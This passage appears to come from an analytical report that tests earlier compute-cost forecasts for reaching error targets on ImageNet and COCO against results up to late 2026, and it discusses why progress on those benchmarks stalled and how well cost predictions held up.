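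The amount of training data is another reason for caution. Both OmniVec systems used public collections such as ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, whereas CoCa's training data included a collection of about 3 billion. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a new vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, and presents this as clearly better than earlier networks trained the same way. The OmniVec systems had more data than ImageNet alone, but a lead of over seven points is surprising and needs independent confirmation.

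If the 6.4% error rate is correct, it could be evidence against the compute curve. With the 2022 exponent, going from 9.0% to 6.4% takes about 40 times the compute, or roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $70 million at the study's price. If *OmniVec2* used much less compute, the curve overestimated how much was needed. Testing this requires knowing the model's training compute and reproducing its score.

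Other recent records come from linear probing, an easier and cheaper procedure in which researchers leave a trained network unchanged and fit only a simple classifier to its output. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a record of 89.3% for this procedure. But *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a vision network from Meta, had already listed 89.3% for another network and, under slightly different rules, 89.5% for a third. CoCa had reached 90.6% in 2022 with a frozen network and a somewhat more elaborate classifier.

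Codesota's *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* still ranks CoCa first and marks the benchmark as saturated. It omits the OmniVec results, but this doesn't show they are wrong, because the site relies partly on submissions and also omits the 2023 Lion result. The best well-supported error by late 2026 is therefore about 8.9%, and the lowest published claim is 6.4%, both above the 5% target.

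### The COCO record

COCO gives a clearer test. The best detector in *DINOv3* scored 66.1% on the validation images, an error of 33.9%, when it examined each image at several sizes, and its error was 34.4% with a single size. The lower error is still almost four points above the 30% target.

The 2020 curve for COCO was nevertheless far too pessimistic. Its exponent was about 45, so going from the 46.7% error of 2020 to 33.9% should have taken (46.7/33.9)^45, or about 2 million, times the compute. At the study's price, this would have cost around $2 trillion. Better methods cannot explain the difference if they improved at the rate measured on ImageNet, tenfold every three years. Five years of improvement at that rate would have cut the cost by a factor of about 46, to more than $40 billion, which nobody has spent on an object detector.

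The projection was also more definite than the data allowed, since a range justified in 2020 would have run from expensive to impossible. At the lower end of the exponent's 95% interval, 29, the same improvement would take about 11,000 times the compute. That would cost $11 billion without better methods and about $240 million with them.

The 2022 version has the opposite problem. With its exponent of 16, cutting error from its starting 38.7% to 30% takes about 59 times the compute and costs around $1 million. Starting from the detector with 36.7% error in the paper's data table would take even less compute. From today's 33.9%, another sevenfold increase should be enough. Companies that train vision networks with billions of parameters can afford this, so cost does not explain why the target has not been met.

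Results from the leading detectors suggest that extra size now helps very little. DINOv3's network has 7 billion parameters, over 20 times as many as EVA-02's, yet its best error is 33.9%, compared with 34.1% for EVA-02. The comparison is not controlled, because the DINOv3 team kept the main network frozen and trained only a small detector on top, while the EVA-02 team adjusted the whole network. But if DINOv3 also used 20 times the compute, the 2022 curve would predict an error of about 28% for it.

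COCO's small training set (118,000 images) and strict scoring of bounding boxes could together produce an error floor. *DINOv3* describes performance on the benchmark as "mostly saturated".

### Why progress on the ImageNet target stalled

Cost may have discouraged some attempts at 5% error. Even at the lowest price above, the projected run costs $56 million, and a company would gain little from a better score on a test from 2012. But nobody is known to have tried a run of that size and stopped for lack of money. Progress on the COCO record also slowed where the projected cost was small.

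Wrong labels make a lower error less worth pursuing, even though they don't make 5% unreachable. *DINOv3* reports another lead on the original labels that almost disappears on other tests. On the original validation labels, its network trails SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder by 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points. The three score between 90.4% and 90.5% on ImageNet-ReaL, an earlier relabelling of the same pictures, and between 81.4% and 81.6% on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set.

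Researchers still use ImageNet. *ViT-5* calls it the most widely used benchmark for comparing vision networks, and uses it to compare models of similar size trained on the same images. Such an experiment can show that a design is better even when its error is far above the record. The DINOv3 team wanted one network that could serve many tasks without fine-tuning, and tested it on depth estimation, video tracking and landmark recognition as well as classification.

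Evaluation has also moved towards harder tasks. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests that combine images with other data, places COCO at its first level, recognition, and describes the field's shift towards reasoning. Much of the effort now goes into general-purpose models, which their developers do not optimise for ImageNet's labels. In the tests by Volkov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 made about three times as many errors as EVA-02 on the original labels.

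The stall probably happened mainly because researchers' goals changed, and the faulty labels gave them a reason to move on. In the Spectrum article, Thompson and colleagues had said that researchers might respond to rising costs by abandoning the work, after which "progress will languish". Researchers did largely stop competing for the lowest ImageNet error, but there is only weak evidence that they stopped because of cost.

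### Which forecasts held

| Forecast | Source | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past yearly gains lead to 5% ImageNet error by 2025 | Trend line in the Spectrum article, which the authors doubted | Failed |
| 5% ImageNet error takes 10^28 FLOP and $100 billion | 2020 version and Spectrum article | Untested, but the authors cut the estimate a hundredfold |
| 5% ImageNet error takes 10^26 FLOP and $1 billion | 2022 version | Untested |
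| 30% COCO error takes 10^32 FLOP and $10^15 | 2020 version | Target not reached, but progress towards it contradicts the curve |
| 30% COCO error takes 10^23 FLOP and $1 million | 2022 version | Target not reached; the estimate is probably too low |
| Training costs rise to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars | Thompson in 2020 | Probably correct for the largest models |
| Performance stagnates without much greater efficiency | Both versions | Cannot be tested, because efficiency improved |

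Thompson forecast in an interview with Synced, a technology news site, that systems costing millions or tens of millions of dollars to train would come to cost "hundreds of millions or billions" if the field continued on its path. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that at least one took more. A run of that size costs between $56 million and $1 billion at the prices above, so the costs of the largest runs have probably reached the range Thompson forecast, though the cost of any particular model can't be determined from Kaplan's statement.

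This forecast did better than the benchmark projections because it didn't depend on an error target. It assumed only that companies would keep paying for more compute, which they did because larger general-purpose models were useful for many tasks. Spending ten times as much can be worthwhile for a model that writes software and answers questions for millions of people, even though it would be a poor investment for a slightly better image classifier. The cost of reaching an ImageNet error target is therefore a poor guide to how much companies will spend on AI.

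Hanson was right that a given result would become cheaper, since better methods have steadily reduced the compute it requires. Leading models did not become cheap, because their developers used the savings to train more capable ones. Large training budgets have so far outlasted the temporary phase Dietterich described, though his ten years run until 2031.

AI as a whole kept improving. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, continued to rise in 2026 while the ImageNet and COCO records barely moved. This contradicts a reading of the study as predicting a general halt, but not the study's own conditional claim, because the field had both more compute and better methods. Testing what would have happened without better methods would mean training 2020 designs with 2026 budgets, and hardly anyone has a reason to pay for that.
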